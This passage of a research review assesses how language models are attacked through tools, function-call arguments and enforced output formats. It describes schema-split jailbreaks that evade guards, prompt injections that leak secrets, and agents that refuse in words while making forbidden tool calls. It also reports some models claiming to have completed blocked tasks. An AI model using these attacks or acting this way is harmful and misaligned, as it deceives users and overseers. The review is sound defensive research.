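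The column without function calling is a better control than the one from 2024, because the model could refuse with or without function calling, and the framing, examples and invented history stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way 98% of the time with function calling and 0% without it. GPT-4o, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave way nearly as often in plain conversation, so their results are weak evidence about function arguments in particular. The gap for Gemini 3 Flash was smaller than Claude's but larger than those of the other three models.

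Claude's 0% also doesn't mean its refusals in chat are secure. An attack that rewrites requests in classical Chinese, without using functions, succeeded against it on 90% of the same requests. That attack took about 11 attempts per request on average, compared with fewer than two for the function attack.

Some of the success rates depend on the scoring threshold. A judge model rated each response, and Liu and colleagues counted a score of at least 60 out of 100 as a success. When they raised the threshold to 100, the success rate fell sharply. The judge seems reasonably accurate here, since three people who scored Claude's responses put the attack's success rate at 97%, compared with the judge's 98%.

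Liu and colleagues also combined four ordinary defences on Claude Sonnet 4.5: a limit on reply length, less random sampling, a safety reminder in the prompt and a safety check. Together, they cut the classical Chinese attack's success rate from 90% to 44%, but the function attack's only from 98% to 78%. Both attacks could retry after a failure, so this is fairly direct evidence that the same defences worked less well against function calls.

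The specialised instruction did much better on Claude and GPT-5.4 but had very little effect on three of the other models. On GPT-4o it cut the success rate of even the 2024 attack only from 90% to 80%, whereas Wu and colleagues' note had cut it to 0%. Their note sat inside the function description and told the model what to write in the argument if it refused, and either or both of these features may have helped. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive. Liu and colleagues call their defence a prototype. It depends on the target model recognising the harm, and they did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it. They also warn that stricter checking can interfere with harmless work.

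Liu and colleagues offer one explanation, based on a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B. Its software, like OpenAI's, places the caller's function definitions in the system message, next to the provider's safety rules, so text the caller controls arrives in the most authoritative part of the context. They observed where the text goes but did not test whether moving it would change the result.

The attacker in this study is a developer-level caller, as in Wu and colleagues' main experiment.

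### Secrets that reach the model through tools

In these attacks, the model composes the text in the arguments, but it can also pass on something it has read, perhaps unintentionally. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, ran 100 scenarios on each of five older models and found that agents sent sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of them, while the replies to users contained almost none. They counted any protected detail that the task did not require as a leak, such as a diagnosis in a booking request. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), however, found that heavy leakage through arguments resulted from adversarial prompts rather than ordinary tasks. *AgentLeak*'s strict definition of a leak and its inclusion of some attacks may explain part of the disagreement.

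Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in the Machine*, studied what happens to a secret when a model has access to tools. They began with an assistant connected to a real email service and a cloud drive that held a secret key. The user asked the assistant to summarise an email, which contained instructions to find the key and send it to the attacker. The attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. The key leaks through an argument of the function call that sends an email.

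Two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, sent the key in 99% of trials. A system prompt that forbade sharing confidential data cut this to 34% for the smaller model and 21% for the larger. When the attacker disguised the planted instructions, for example by writing them in another language, the rates rose to 97% and 94%.

The researchers then compared six open-weight models with and without tools. Without tools, the system prompt contained a four-digit number and an instruction to protect it. With tools, the number was in the user's email, notes, calendar or cloud storage, and the model still had instructions to keep it secret. The researchers counted a leak when the number appeared in the model's response, so these figures reflect the secret's source more than the channel through which it leaked.

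Without tools, five of the models leaked a secret in at most 7% of attempts, and the sixth, Llama 3.1 70B, did so in 39%. When an attacker writing as the user asked for a secret held in a tool, the rates rose to between 17% and 80%. Gemma 2 27B's rate increased from 7% to 80%. When a third party planted instructions in one tool to extract the secret from another, the rates were lower, between 5% and 56%.

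Three of four models leaked less to a dishonest user when Evertz and colleagues retested them with their built-in tool training instead of a general prompt that explained how to call tools. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 31% to 20%. All three still leaked far more than they did without tools. The exception was the smallest, a 1-billion-parameter model, which had struggled with the general prompt and may have become easier to exploit because it could now use the tools properly.

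In the version without tools, five defences reduced the average success of 14 attacks from 15% to 8% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 22% to 13% on the 70B model. With a single tool, defences reduced leaks from 58% to 45% on the smaller model and from 67% to 14% on the larger. The last figure overstates how well the defences transferred, because the most effective one, Meta's PromptGuard classifier, owed much of its effect to blocking tool use altogether, which kept the assistant from opening the calendar that held the information.

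### Chat attacks moved into tool results

A third party who can only plant text must get the model to act on it, and could try attacks developed for chat. Corrêa, Bunn and colleagues (2026) tried two of these in *PAIR transfers, CipherChat does not*. In PAIR, a second model repeatedly rewrites an instruction in ordinary language, using the target's responses to make it more persuasive. CipherChat encodes the instruction, for instance in Base64 or Morse code.

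The user asked an agent to do something harmless, such as summarising a file that contained the attacker's instruction. The attack succeeded if the agent then made a tool call the user had not requested, such as deleting the file or messaging its contents to somebody. The prohibited output was an action, whereas Wu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues looked for harmful text.

PAIR succeeded in 19 of 75 trials (25%) on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with up to 20 rewrites per trial, and in 19% of trials on a 7-billion-parameter version. CipherChat failed in every trial on both models, with all three encodings. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that CipherChat failed because of the channel, since an agent reading a file treats encoded text as data and has no reason to decode it. They argue that the models' limited ability can't explain the failures, because the larger model would then have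 complied at least occasionally.

That argument is weak because both models are small and there was no control in which the user sent them the same encoded instructions directly. When Evertz and colleagues put encoded requests in the user's message, neither of their Llama models leaked the secret in any of 100 attempts, and those models were larger and used no tools. A fair test of whether tool results resist encoded attacks would need a model that, like GPT-4 in 2023, follows encoded instructions when they come from the user.

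## Structured output and the loss of the option to refuse

Forcing a function call stops a model from declining in prose, but the model can still refuse in a free-text argument. Enforcing a format can remove that option too. For example, if an application asks a model to score job applicants by their religion and accepts only a number from 1 to 10, the model cannot give a valid reply that declines the request.

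### How a service enforces a format

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the usual method for producing structured output. The service converts the developer's JSON schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid reply. After each token, the software works out which tokens the rules allow next. For example, an opening brace is valid at the start of a record, while only tokens that continue a field name are valid partway through it.

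The model scores every token as usual. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the software leaves the scores of valid tokens alone and sets all the others to minus infinity:

$$z'_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } i \in M_t \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad p'_i = \frac{e^{z'_i}}{\sum_j e^{z'_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $M_t$ is the set of tokens that are valid at step $t$, and $p'_i$ is the probability with which the software then picks token $i$. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, an invalid token has no chance of appearing. The valid tokens keep their proportions to one another and grow until they add up to 1, so for any valid token the formula comes to the same thing as

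$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in M_t} p_j}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the token would have had without the format.

Suppose a user asks for something prohibited and the application requires a JSON record. The model might assign these probabilities to the first token of its reply:

| First token | Without the format | With the format |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a refusal | 0.97 | 0 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0 |
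| Opening brace | 0.018 | 0.90 |
| Opening brace and quotation mark | 0.002 | 0.10 |

The two valid tokens had a combined probability of 0.02, so the format multiplies each of them by 50. A model that was almost certain to refuse now starts filling in the record every time. The rescaling also discards how strongly the model favoured refusing. If the refusal had started with a probability of 0.50 and the two valid tokens with 0.36 and 0.04, the last column would be the same.

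The mask only removes options, so wherever the format leaves a choice, the model can still favour a harmless value over a harmful one. Whether it does depends on its training.

### Requested formats and enforced formats

When a developer only describes the format in the prompt, a model can refuse by ignoring it. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a version of GPT-4o trained to follow schemas matched complicated ones 93% of the time, and 100% with enforcement. Enforcement makes the output more reliable for developers, but it also removes this way of refusing.

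OpenAI's older JSON mode falls between the two. It guarantees valid JSON but no particular fields, so a model could decline in a field it makes up. OpenAI also requires developers to ask for JSON in the prompt, because otherwise the model may write whitespace until it reaches its length limit. JSON allows whitespace between elements, and the enforcement only blocks invalid JSON.

Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas wrapped prompts in data structures, which tested whether a model recognises harm in an unusual form, but no software prevented the model from refusing. An attack that depends on software enforcing the output format fails if the service only asks the model for that format.

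### The format as a second input

A structured output request includes a prompt and a schema that sets the output format. The schema can hold a lot of text in its field names, descriptions and lists of permitted values. OpenAI allows up to 120,000 characters of names and permitted values in a single schema, roughly 20,000 words.

Text in a schema can affect the reply in two ways. First, the model may read it. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide, the service automatically adds a system prompt that explains the format. Second, the grammar can force the model to write it. Where the format permits only one value, that value's probability rises to 1, even if the model had given it a low probability. The forced words then appear in the reply as if the model had chosen them, and the model continues from there, as it would from a prefilled answer.

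A guard that reads only the prompt misses anything placed in the schema. Services may also handle prompts and schemas differently in other ways. Anthropic, for example, stores compiled schemas separately from messages and tells healthcare customers to keep patient information out of schemas, because the stored schemas do not get the same protection as messages.

*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing prompt-based attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with JBShield, a guard that looks for signs of an attack only in the prompt and in the model's internal response to it. JBShield cut the success rate of every attack to below 1%. When the researchers moved the harmful material into the output format and left a harmless prompt, success rates ranged from 48% to 100% and were identical with and without the guard. The exact rates for two of the attacks, which used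 Zulu and Base64, are unreliable because the judge could not read the text properly, but the guard made no difference to the other three either.

### Guards that read the format

Zhang and colleagues' main experiments covered 13 models and five standard sets of harmful requests. As a baseline, they sent GPT-4o the 520 plain requests in AdvBench, and six (1.1%) produced harmful content. About 94% of the replies were short stock refusals, which the researchers think came from a filter outside the model. They attribute the other 25 refusals, which were longer, to the model's own training. GPT-4o resisted plain requests best on AdvBench. On the other four sets, such requests succeeded between 5% and 34% of the time.

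Writing the harmful request into the format raised the average success rate to 95.8% across GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers then added grammar auditing, in which a guard model checks the format before the main model runs. With Meta's Llama Guard 3 as the guard, the average fell to 7.9%. This attack is easy to stop by checking the format, because the request is written there in plain words.

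The stronger attack splits a request between the prompt and the format so that neither half looks harmful, and the model combines them. Its success rate, averaged over the five sets of requests, was between 94.3% and 99.5% on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The audit of the format caught fewer than 2% of these attempts, leaving success rates of 92.7% to 97.8%.

Less capable models complied less often, though this was not a sign of better defences. GPT-4o mini complied 86% of the time, and the researchers attributed its lower rate to failures to reassemble the request. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, complied 24% of the time.

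A guard that reads both inputs could in principle reassemble the request. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as both the guard and the target. On AdvBench, 75.8% of the attacks still succeeded, compared with 99.8% without a guard. The best prompt guard, by contrast, cut the success rate of a leading prompt-based attack from 96% to 26%.

The researchers calculated the 75.8% figure by subtracting the share of attacks the guard detected, 24.2%, from 100%. Llama Guard, given both inputs, detected slightly more, 28.6%, which would leave about 71%. They don't report how often any of these guards raised false alarms on ordinary formats. A GPT-4o model also judged whether attacks succeeded, so the target, guard and judge in this test all came from one model family.

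Zhang and colleagues explain the low detection rate by saying that modern schemas are too complex for language models to audit reliably. Their own results suggest another explanation, since GPT-4o could evidently put the halves together, and did so almost every time as the target, but usually did not as the guard. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas found that small judges recognised far more harm after copying out the text of a data structure. Making the guard write out the reassembled request before judging it might help in the same way, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

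Detection fell to 5% when the attacker sent the two halves in separate turns, because the guard checked each request alone. The researchers consider it impractical to check the whole conversation at every turn, since the guard would need to process as much text and reason as well as the model it protects. Using a provider's records of recent requests, which Kothamasu and colleagues discuss as a defence against split tasks, would be similarly demanding.

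None of these guards read the reply. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking replies is slow and expensive, and that a check on the reply alone must sometimes be wrong, because a harmful reply in a record can look exactly like the record a safety researcher would produce when logging harmful questions and answers. They did not measure how many attacks such a check would miss.

### Whether training can still help

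Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal safety training cannot stop these attacks on its own. The masking formula supports part of this argument, because the grammar can block a refusal and blocks the token that ends the reply until the record is complete. A model that has learned to stop when it notices harm therefore cannot do so.

Some of their results are evidence against this. In a case study of Phi-3.5-MoE, they wrote a harmful request into the format and examined the probabilities of the next few tokens. Refusals disappeared, but harmless continuations remained highly probable. Harmful continuations became the most likely only after they added a system prompt to the attack.

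They also tested Circuit Breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal state when it begins to produce something harmful. They compared Llama 3 8B with and without it on 50 requests:

| Attack | Original model | With Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 82% | 6% |
| Request written into the format | 84% | 32% |
| Both together | 94% | 78% |
| Request split between prompt and format | 24% | 14% |

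The method helped considerably against an attack that used the format, though less than against one that used only the prompt. It did little against the two combined. The last row gives almost no evidence about the defence, because the small model could rarely reassemble the request. On harmless tasks, the two versions followed formats about equally well. There were only 50 requests, so each one accounts for two percentage points. The researchers had no commercial model with this protection to test.

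The clearest evidence comes from a separate group. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, left the harmful request in the prompt in plain words and changed only the output format, requiring valid code in an ordinary programming language. The format contained nothing harmful, so auditing it would have found nothing. A guard that read the prompt would have had a good chance of catching the request, but the researchers did not test one. They assume that developers of open models cannot control what filters people run, and that filters on commercial services add unwelcome delay.

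The researchers tested ten models on 502 requests for malicious code from two benchmarks. They ran five open models of up to 32 billion parameters themselves and used commercial services to access the other five, which were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss-120b and two MiniMax models. A judge model scored each reply on whether it contained harmful content and, separately, on whether the code fulfilled the request.

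| Average over five models | Plain request | Same request, code enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, models run locally | 54.9% | 81.8% |
| Code does what was asked, models run locally | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| Harmful content, models behind commercial services | 22.0% | 67.4% |
| Code does what was asked, models behind commercial services | 11.0% | 36.6% |

The prompt is identical in both columns, so the difference comes from the enforced format. The effect was larger on the commercial services, where models refused plain requests more often. Llama 3 8B already produced harmful content for 60% of plain requests on one benchmark, and the enforced format raised this only to 63%. By the stricter measure, forcing a model to write code often produced output that looked harmful but did not accomplish the task. The judge agreed with human ratings on 87 of 100 sampled replies for the first measure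 and 85 for the second, which makes the smaller differences uncertain but not a gap of 45 points.

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did better than the other commercially hosted models, at around 50%. Both often replied with a placeholder statement that does nothing, which is a kind of refusal in code. This refusal was easy to block because it always took the same form. When the researchers excluded the statement from the grammar, GPT-5's rate on one benchmark rose from 55% to 70%.

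Zhang, Lu and Li therefore trained models to decline in many forms. For each of 2,000 malicious prompts, they taught the models to prefer a written refusal to harmless code, and harmless code to harmful code. They picked the harmless code at random from a public collection, and it was unrelated to the request. The training also included 40,000 ordinary programming tasks to preserve the models' usefulness. For comparison, they trained other copies to prefer written refusals to harmful code, with no harmless code as an alternative.

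In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of replies that were harmful when the model could answer freely, and the second is the share when it had to write code. Both are averages over the two benchmarks.

| Model | Original | Trained on written refusals | Trained on refusals and harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 28% / 83% | 5% / 77% | 2% / 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72% / 84% | 34% / 46% | 23% / 6% |
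| Llama 3 8B | 54% / 67% | 10% / 47% | 5% / 8% |

Training on written refusals worked well for text replies, but almost none of the benefit carried over when Qwen2.5-Coder was forced to answer in code. On the other two models, the training cut harmful replies in code from 84% to 46% and from 67% to 47%, perhaps because it also taught them to avoid the harmful code itself. Adding harmless code to the training data brought the rate below 10% on all three models.

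The researchers then let an attacker revise the grammar up to ten times per request to rule out whatever harmless code the model had produced. The attack success rate stayed between 4% and 13%. An attacker can ban one placeholder, but banning every harmless program would also ban most of what a harmful program needs.

The defence made some models worse at programming. On standard tests, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 67% of problems on the first try after the training, down from 69%, while Qwen2.5 improved slightly. Llama 3 fell from 54% to 47%, a larger drop than the "acceptable" loss the researchers describe. They also do not discuss a practical problem. If the model mistakes a legitimate request for a harmful one, the developer gets working but irrelevant code and no sign that the model declined.

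So the claim that internal training cannot help is too broad. Enforcing a format can defeat training that teaches the model one way of refusing, and the defence is to teach it something harmless to write within the format. How far this protection extends is unknown, because Zhang, Lu and Li tested it only on requests for code stated openly in the prompt. They did not test it against formats that insert words into the reply, against requests split into parts, or in combination with a persuasive prompt, which is where Circuit Breakers did worst.

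### Leaving room for a refusal

Many formats allow a refusal. The model can write "I can't help with that" in a text field, or leave a field blank if the format permits it. OpenAI advises developers who process user-written input to tell the model to return empty values or a set sentence when the input doesn't suit the task. The advice is meant to prevent invented data, since a model will otherwise try to fill the record whatever the input, but a model can also use the instruction to decline. Formats that accept only numbers, yes-or-no values or fixed labels don't allow a refusal unless the developer adds a label for it.

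A text field probably does not fully restore the option to refuse. If refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, as Qi and colleagues argue, a model that must open with a brace and a field name has already passed the point where it would usually refuse. This fits the Phi-3.5-MoE case study, in which the model refused a plain request almost every time, and a JSON format alone cut the probability of refusal by about half.

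The other approach is to put the refusal outside the format altogether. The three large providers handle this differently:

| Provider | If the model refuses | If a filter intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A separate refusal field replaces the record | Generation stops and the record may be incomplete |
| Anthropic | The stop reason is "refusal" and the reply may not match the schema | The stop reason is also "refusal" |
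| Google | Its guide describes no separate signal | The request fails with an error, or the content comes back empty |

OpenAI's structured output feature has had a refusal field since its launch in August 2024, when OpenAI stated that the model could still refuse unsafe requests. Anthropic gives a refusal precedence over the schema. The response still carries the ordinary status code for success, so an application that checks only for errors will try to read the refusal as data. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* adds that, from Claude 4 onwards, classifiers that interrupt a reply also produce the refusal stop reason, with a category and an explanation. Anthropic warns that a schema field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may itself prompt a refusal.

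Google's *Structured outputs* guide for Gemini tells developers to check values and to handle replies that fit the schema but are wrong. Gemini's protection comes from filters. Under Google's *Safety settings*, a blocked reply produces an error instead of the content, but the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a similar arrangement, where the filter empties the reply and gives the model no feedback. A developer who wants Gemini to be able to decline in a structured reply would do best to build that option into the schema, for example as a second type of record.

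Zhang and colleagues propose that services always keep certain refusal tokens available, whatever the format allows. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to offer something like this already, though neither company explains in these guides how a refusal gets past the grammar. It has not been enough to stop the split attack, which succeeded in nearly every case against the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI launched with the refusal field, and at a similar rate against GPT-5.

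The most likely reason is that an option to refuse helps only if the model recognises the harm while it can still refuse. In the split attack, the harm appears when the model combines the halves, which may be after it has begun the record. Reasoning beforehand could help the model recognise the harm sooner. Anthropic applies the grammar only to the final reply, not to the model's thinking, so a Claude model could work out what a request is asking for before its first constrained token. But GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 are also reasoning models, and they complied more than 94% of the time.

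Neither study tested this on Claude. Zhang and colleagues left out Anthropic's models because the company's interface did not offer enforced formats at the time. Anthropic has since added them, introducing them in November 2025 and making them generally available in February 2026, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025).

Zhang and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the attack in early 2025. They also notified the maintainers of xgrammar, a widely used open-source program for enforcing formats, who acknowledged the vulnerability. The researchers report no specific fix from either company, but note that they cannot see changes made inside closed systems. The split attack still worked on GPT-5, which OpenAI released several months after the disclosure.

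## Refusing in words while acting through tools

The attacks on function arguments and enforced formats elicited prohibited text. When the prohibited output is an action, an agent can refuse the request in its reply to the user and still carry it out through a tool call.

### Browser agents and AgentHarm

Some of the earliest evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, first released in October 2024, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) gave eight models control of a web browser and openly asked them to carry out 100 harmful tasks. About half involved spreading harmful text, such as a defamatory post, and the rest involved harmful actions, such as guessing someone's password. The researchers also made matching requests to the same models in chat.

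GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. The gap was smallest for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, which attempted 11% and 10% of the tasks as agents. When people reworded the requests that the agents had refused, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 tasks. The comparison between chat and browser is not perfectly matched, because the browser tasks included details an agent needs, such as a recipient's email address.

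Kumar and colleagues tested two possible causes in chat. Giving the models tools, such as one for sending email, barely changed how often they refused. Putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the request weakened refusals only in Gemini 1.5. They suspect that refusals fail when an agent has a long context and tools together, because developers had done little safety training in that setting. By contrast, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* finds that the presence of a tool alone changes much about how models refuse.

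In some of the logs, the agent apologised but continued with the task. One agent was told to get into another person's account by answering his security question. It apologised several times, then decided to click on the question to see if it could switch to one it could answer.

In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 openly malicious tasks that need several tool calls, and similar chat requests for 76 of them. All four models they compared refused more often in chat.

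| Refusals of direct requests | Agent tasks | Chat versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% |

These percentages are all multiples of one in 44, so the sample may have been smaller than 76. If it was 44, the gap for each Claude model is three tasks. The gaps were mostly wider with a jailbreak template added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then refused 29.5% of the agent tasks and 72.7% of the chat versions, but Claude 3 Haiku refused more often as an agent than in chat.

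AgentHarm also contains an early sign of agents that act and then refuse. On the main set of tasks, forcing Claude 3 Opus to call a tool barely changed its refusal rate, which went from 85.2% to 84.5%, but roughly doubled its score for carrying out harmful tasks, from 14.4% to 29.5%. The score includes credit for individual steps, so the model probably made the forced call and then declined to continue.

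Neither study counted how often a refusal and a harmful action occurred in the same run. An agent with a 50% refusal rate and a 50% harm score might refuse half of its tasks and complete the other half, or it might complete the same tasks it refuses.

### Scoring words and calls in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP* (February 2026) measures how often models refuse in words while acting through tools. It tests six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5) as assistants in six fields: drug trials, finance, education, human resources, law and computer infrastructure. Each assistant had four or five simulated tools, which returned data containing planted personal details.

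In each field, seven scenarios involved requests for forbidden data, for example by claiming authority or inventing an emergency, and two involved requests for permitted data. Every scenario ran under the three system prompts: neutral, safety (check authorisation first) and tool-encouraging. The experiment also varied whether outside rules were absent, recorded forbidden calls or blocked them. Of the 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 involved requests for forbidden data.

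A program decided whether each call was forbidden, so no judge model affected that part of the scoring. Pattern matching then looked for refusals and planted personal details in the model's final reply. If $F(x)$ is the set of forbidden calls that the model attempted in run $x$, the study's two measures of failure are

$$\text{GAP}(x) = \big[F(x) \neq \emptyset\big] \land \text{refusal}(x) \land \neg\,\text{pii}(x)$$

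$$\text{LEAK}(x) = \big[F(x) \neq \emptyset\big] \land \text{pii}(x)$$

where $\text{refusal}(x)$ means that the reply contains a refusal and $\text{pii}(x)$ means that it contains planted personal details. A GAP run is contradictory, since the model attempts a forbidden call and its reply refuses. In a LEAK run, the reply gives the data away. A low GAP rate is not a sign of safety, because a model that never refuses has no contradictory runs.

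GPT-5.2 had the highest GAP rates of the six models.

| GPT-5.2, runs asking for forbidden data | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forbidden call | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Forbidden call, reply refuses (GAP) | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Forbidden call, reply discloses data (LEAK) | 46% | 19% | 54% |

Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in text, without disclosing personal details, in 266 runs. It had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them:

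$$\frac{211}{266} = 79.3\%$$

Under this prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in its text reply in 266 of about 750 runs, but in 211 of those refusals (79.3%) it acted through tools anyway. Someone who read only the replies would have counted all 266 as safe. The 211 contradictory runs make up the 28% in the table, and GPT-5.2 disclosed data outright about twice as often as it contradicted a refusal. The share of refusals contradicted by tool use was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34% and 53% for the other four models.

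GPT-5.2 also sometimes replaced a value, such as a social security number, with a redaction marker in its reply but included the real value in its tool call arguments, so a filter that checked only the reply would have missed it.

Half of the prompts named a tool and half only described the goal. Naming the tool made a significant difference only for GPT-5.2, of about ten percentage points, so the models were not simply obeying requests that named one.

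### Fewer calls or better judgement

How readily a model uses tools explains most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead under the neutral prompt and most of the safety prompt's effect. Each cell below gives the share under the neutral prompt, then under the safety prompt.

| Model | No forbidden call | No call of any kind | No forbidden call, among runs with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% / 95% | 74% / 93% | 24% / 33% |
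| GPT-5.2 | 31% / 73% | 22% / 67% | 11% / 15% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% / 57% | 21% / 49% | 15% / 15% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% / 64% | 19% / 58% | 14% / 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% / 60% | 14% / 53% | 11% / 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% / 38% | 7% / 23% | 14% / 19% |

The safety prompt helped every model, but almost entirely by getting it to make no tool calls. When a model did make a call, the prompt barely changed the chance that it would avoid a forbidden one. Cartagena and Teixeira interpret the last column as a sign that all six models reason about safety in a similarly limited way when they use tools.

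That reading is too strong. A model that properly refuses a forbidden request makes no tool call, so the last column leaves out the runs in which the models behaved best. The scoring also makes the models' results more alike, because in four of the six fields any call to a tool that reads data counts as forbidden. A model that uses its tools at all will therefore usually fail.

When a model makes no tool call on a harmful request, this could reflect good judgement or a general reluctance to use tools. Telling these apart requires knowing how often the model uses tools for permitted requests. *Behavior Beyond Text* reports these rates for some open models. Command R 7B called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but also on only 40% of harmless ones, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. Part of Command R 7B's apparent caution was therefore a general reluctance to use tools.

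### What safety wording and enforced rules left behind

With the safety prompt, the six models still produced 219 contradictory runs, about 5% of the runs that asked for forbidden data. The legal assistants produced 108 of these, although they made fewer forbidden calls than assistants in most other fields. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that words like "privilege" and "confidentiality" reliably triggered a written refusal but did not stop the call.

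The outside rules reduced leaks by 5 to 34 percentage points under the tool-encouraging prompt, where the models behaved worst, and by 2 to 13 points under the safety prompt.

The number of runs with an attempted forbidden call did not measurably fall, but the design made a fall unlikely. The model learned of a rule only when it blocked a call. By then the run already counted as unsafe, and the next run started afresh. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a blocked model tries again. Cartagena and Teixeira report preliminary observations that some models stopped after a denial and others retried aggressively with different tools. In extreme cases, a model reported that it had completed a task the rules had blocked.

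Some models also seemed to count on such rules. In one run, Claude recognised in its reasoning that a role-play request was an attempt at manipulation and resolved not to go along with it. It then decided to use the tools anyway and "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". It requested four sets of credentials for live systems. The rules blocked the requests, but without them the tools would have returned the credentials. A keyword classifier found a similar pattern, a recognised risk followed by a forbidden call, in 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs without blocking. The classifier is unvalidated, so the proportion is only approximate. If the pattern is common, permission could go unchecked when the developer relies on the model to check it and the model relies on the developer's controls.

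### When a refusal comes after the call

Cartagena and Teixeira describe the models in their contradictory runs as refusing in text and acting at the same time. Their scoring can't establish that timing, because it checks only the final reply for a refusal, and that reply comes after all the tool calls. A model may have read the data and then declined to share it.

They respond that 167 of the 219 contradictory runs contained one forbidden call and the other 52 contained two, which they consider hard to explain as exploration. But a model that explores once and then corrects itself would also make one call and stop. Their stronger argument is that the call is the violation, since the query reaches the database whatever the model writes afterwards. That is right for a patient's record that the user has no right to open, but less convincing when the harm comes at the end of a task, as when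 an agent drafts a threatening message and then refuses to send it.

Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEARENA*, used a four-level scale that separates these cases: the agent refuses at once, starts and then refuses, tries and fails, or completes the task. They counted the first two as refusals, whereas *Mind the GAP* counts an agent as unsafe if it attempts a forbidden call before refusing. Even with late refusals counted as refusals, GPT-4o attempted 68.7% of 250 harmful tasks in their tests of web agents, and completed 34.7%.

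The totals in *Mind the GAP* suggest that blocking tool calls is another source of late refusals. The rates for each model and prompt imply about 1,000 contradictory runs, of which only 511 came from the two settings where nothing blocked the calls. Those settings made up two thirds of all runs, so contradictory runs were about twice as common when the rules were blocking calls.

A likely reason is that a blocked model receives a denial, which the system prompt tells it to read and adjust to. If it then tells the user that it cannot provide the data, the scoring records a refusal, although the model is only reporting the denial. The 79.3% for GPT-5.2 covers all three settings and probably includes runs of this kind. The 511 others, about 10% of the runs in which a forbidden call went through, are harder to dismiss.

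The simulated tools may inflate the counts too. They returned all their data to anyone, with no login and no limit on requests. Cartagena and Teixeira treat the results obtained without blocking as an upper bound on what models would attempt in a real system. However, the tool descriptions stated that the data was sensitive, which is more warning than many real tools give.

Some calls made for legitimate requests also broke the rules. If the rules wrongly flagged calls equally often for forbidden requests, the share of runs without a forbidden call would be up to five percentage points higher for five of the models. For DeepSeek, it would rise from 21% to at most 35% under the neutral prompt. These corrections would not close the gap between what the models wrote and what they did.

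### The same prompts with and without a transfer tool

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tried to isolate the effect of having a tool. They gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B the same prompts with and without a tool for making transfers in a simulated bank. The rules banned transfers above $1,000 and attempts to get around the limit by splitting a payment. The requests were ordinary instructions with no jailbreaks. The table shows how often each model attempted or made a forbidden transfer when it had the tool.

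| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Request that needs arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claimed administrator's override | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Llama never gave advice that broke the rules when it had no tool, but with the tool it broke them even on most plain requests. This is good evidence that a model can apply a rule in conversation and fail to apply it when acting.

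The evidence from Mistral is weaker. Yu and colleagues state that both models complied perfectly in text, but Mistral's written advice broke the rules in 18% of the emergency requests, the same share as with the tool. They also report that forbidden transfers occurred only when the models had tools, but a model without a tool can't make a transfer. The fair comparison is between rule-breaking advice and forbidden transfers, and for Mistral it shows a large gap on some kinds of request and none on others.

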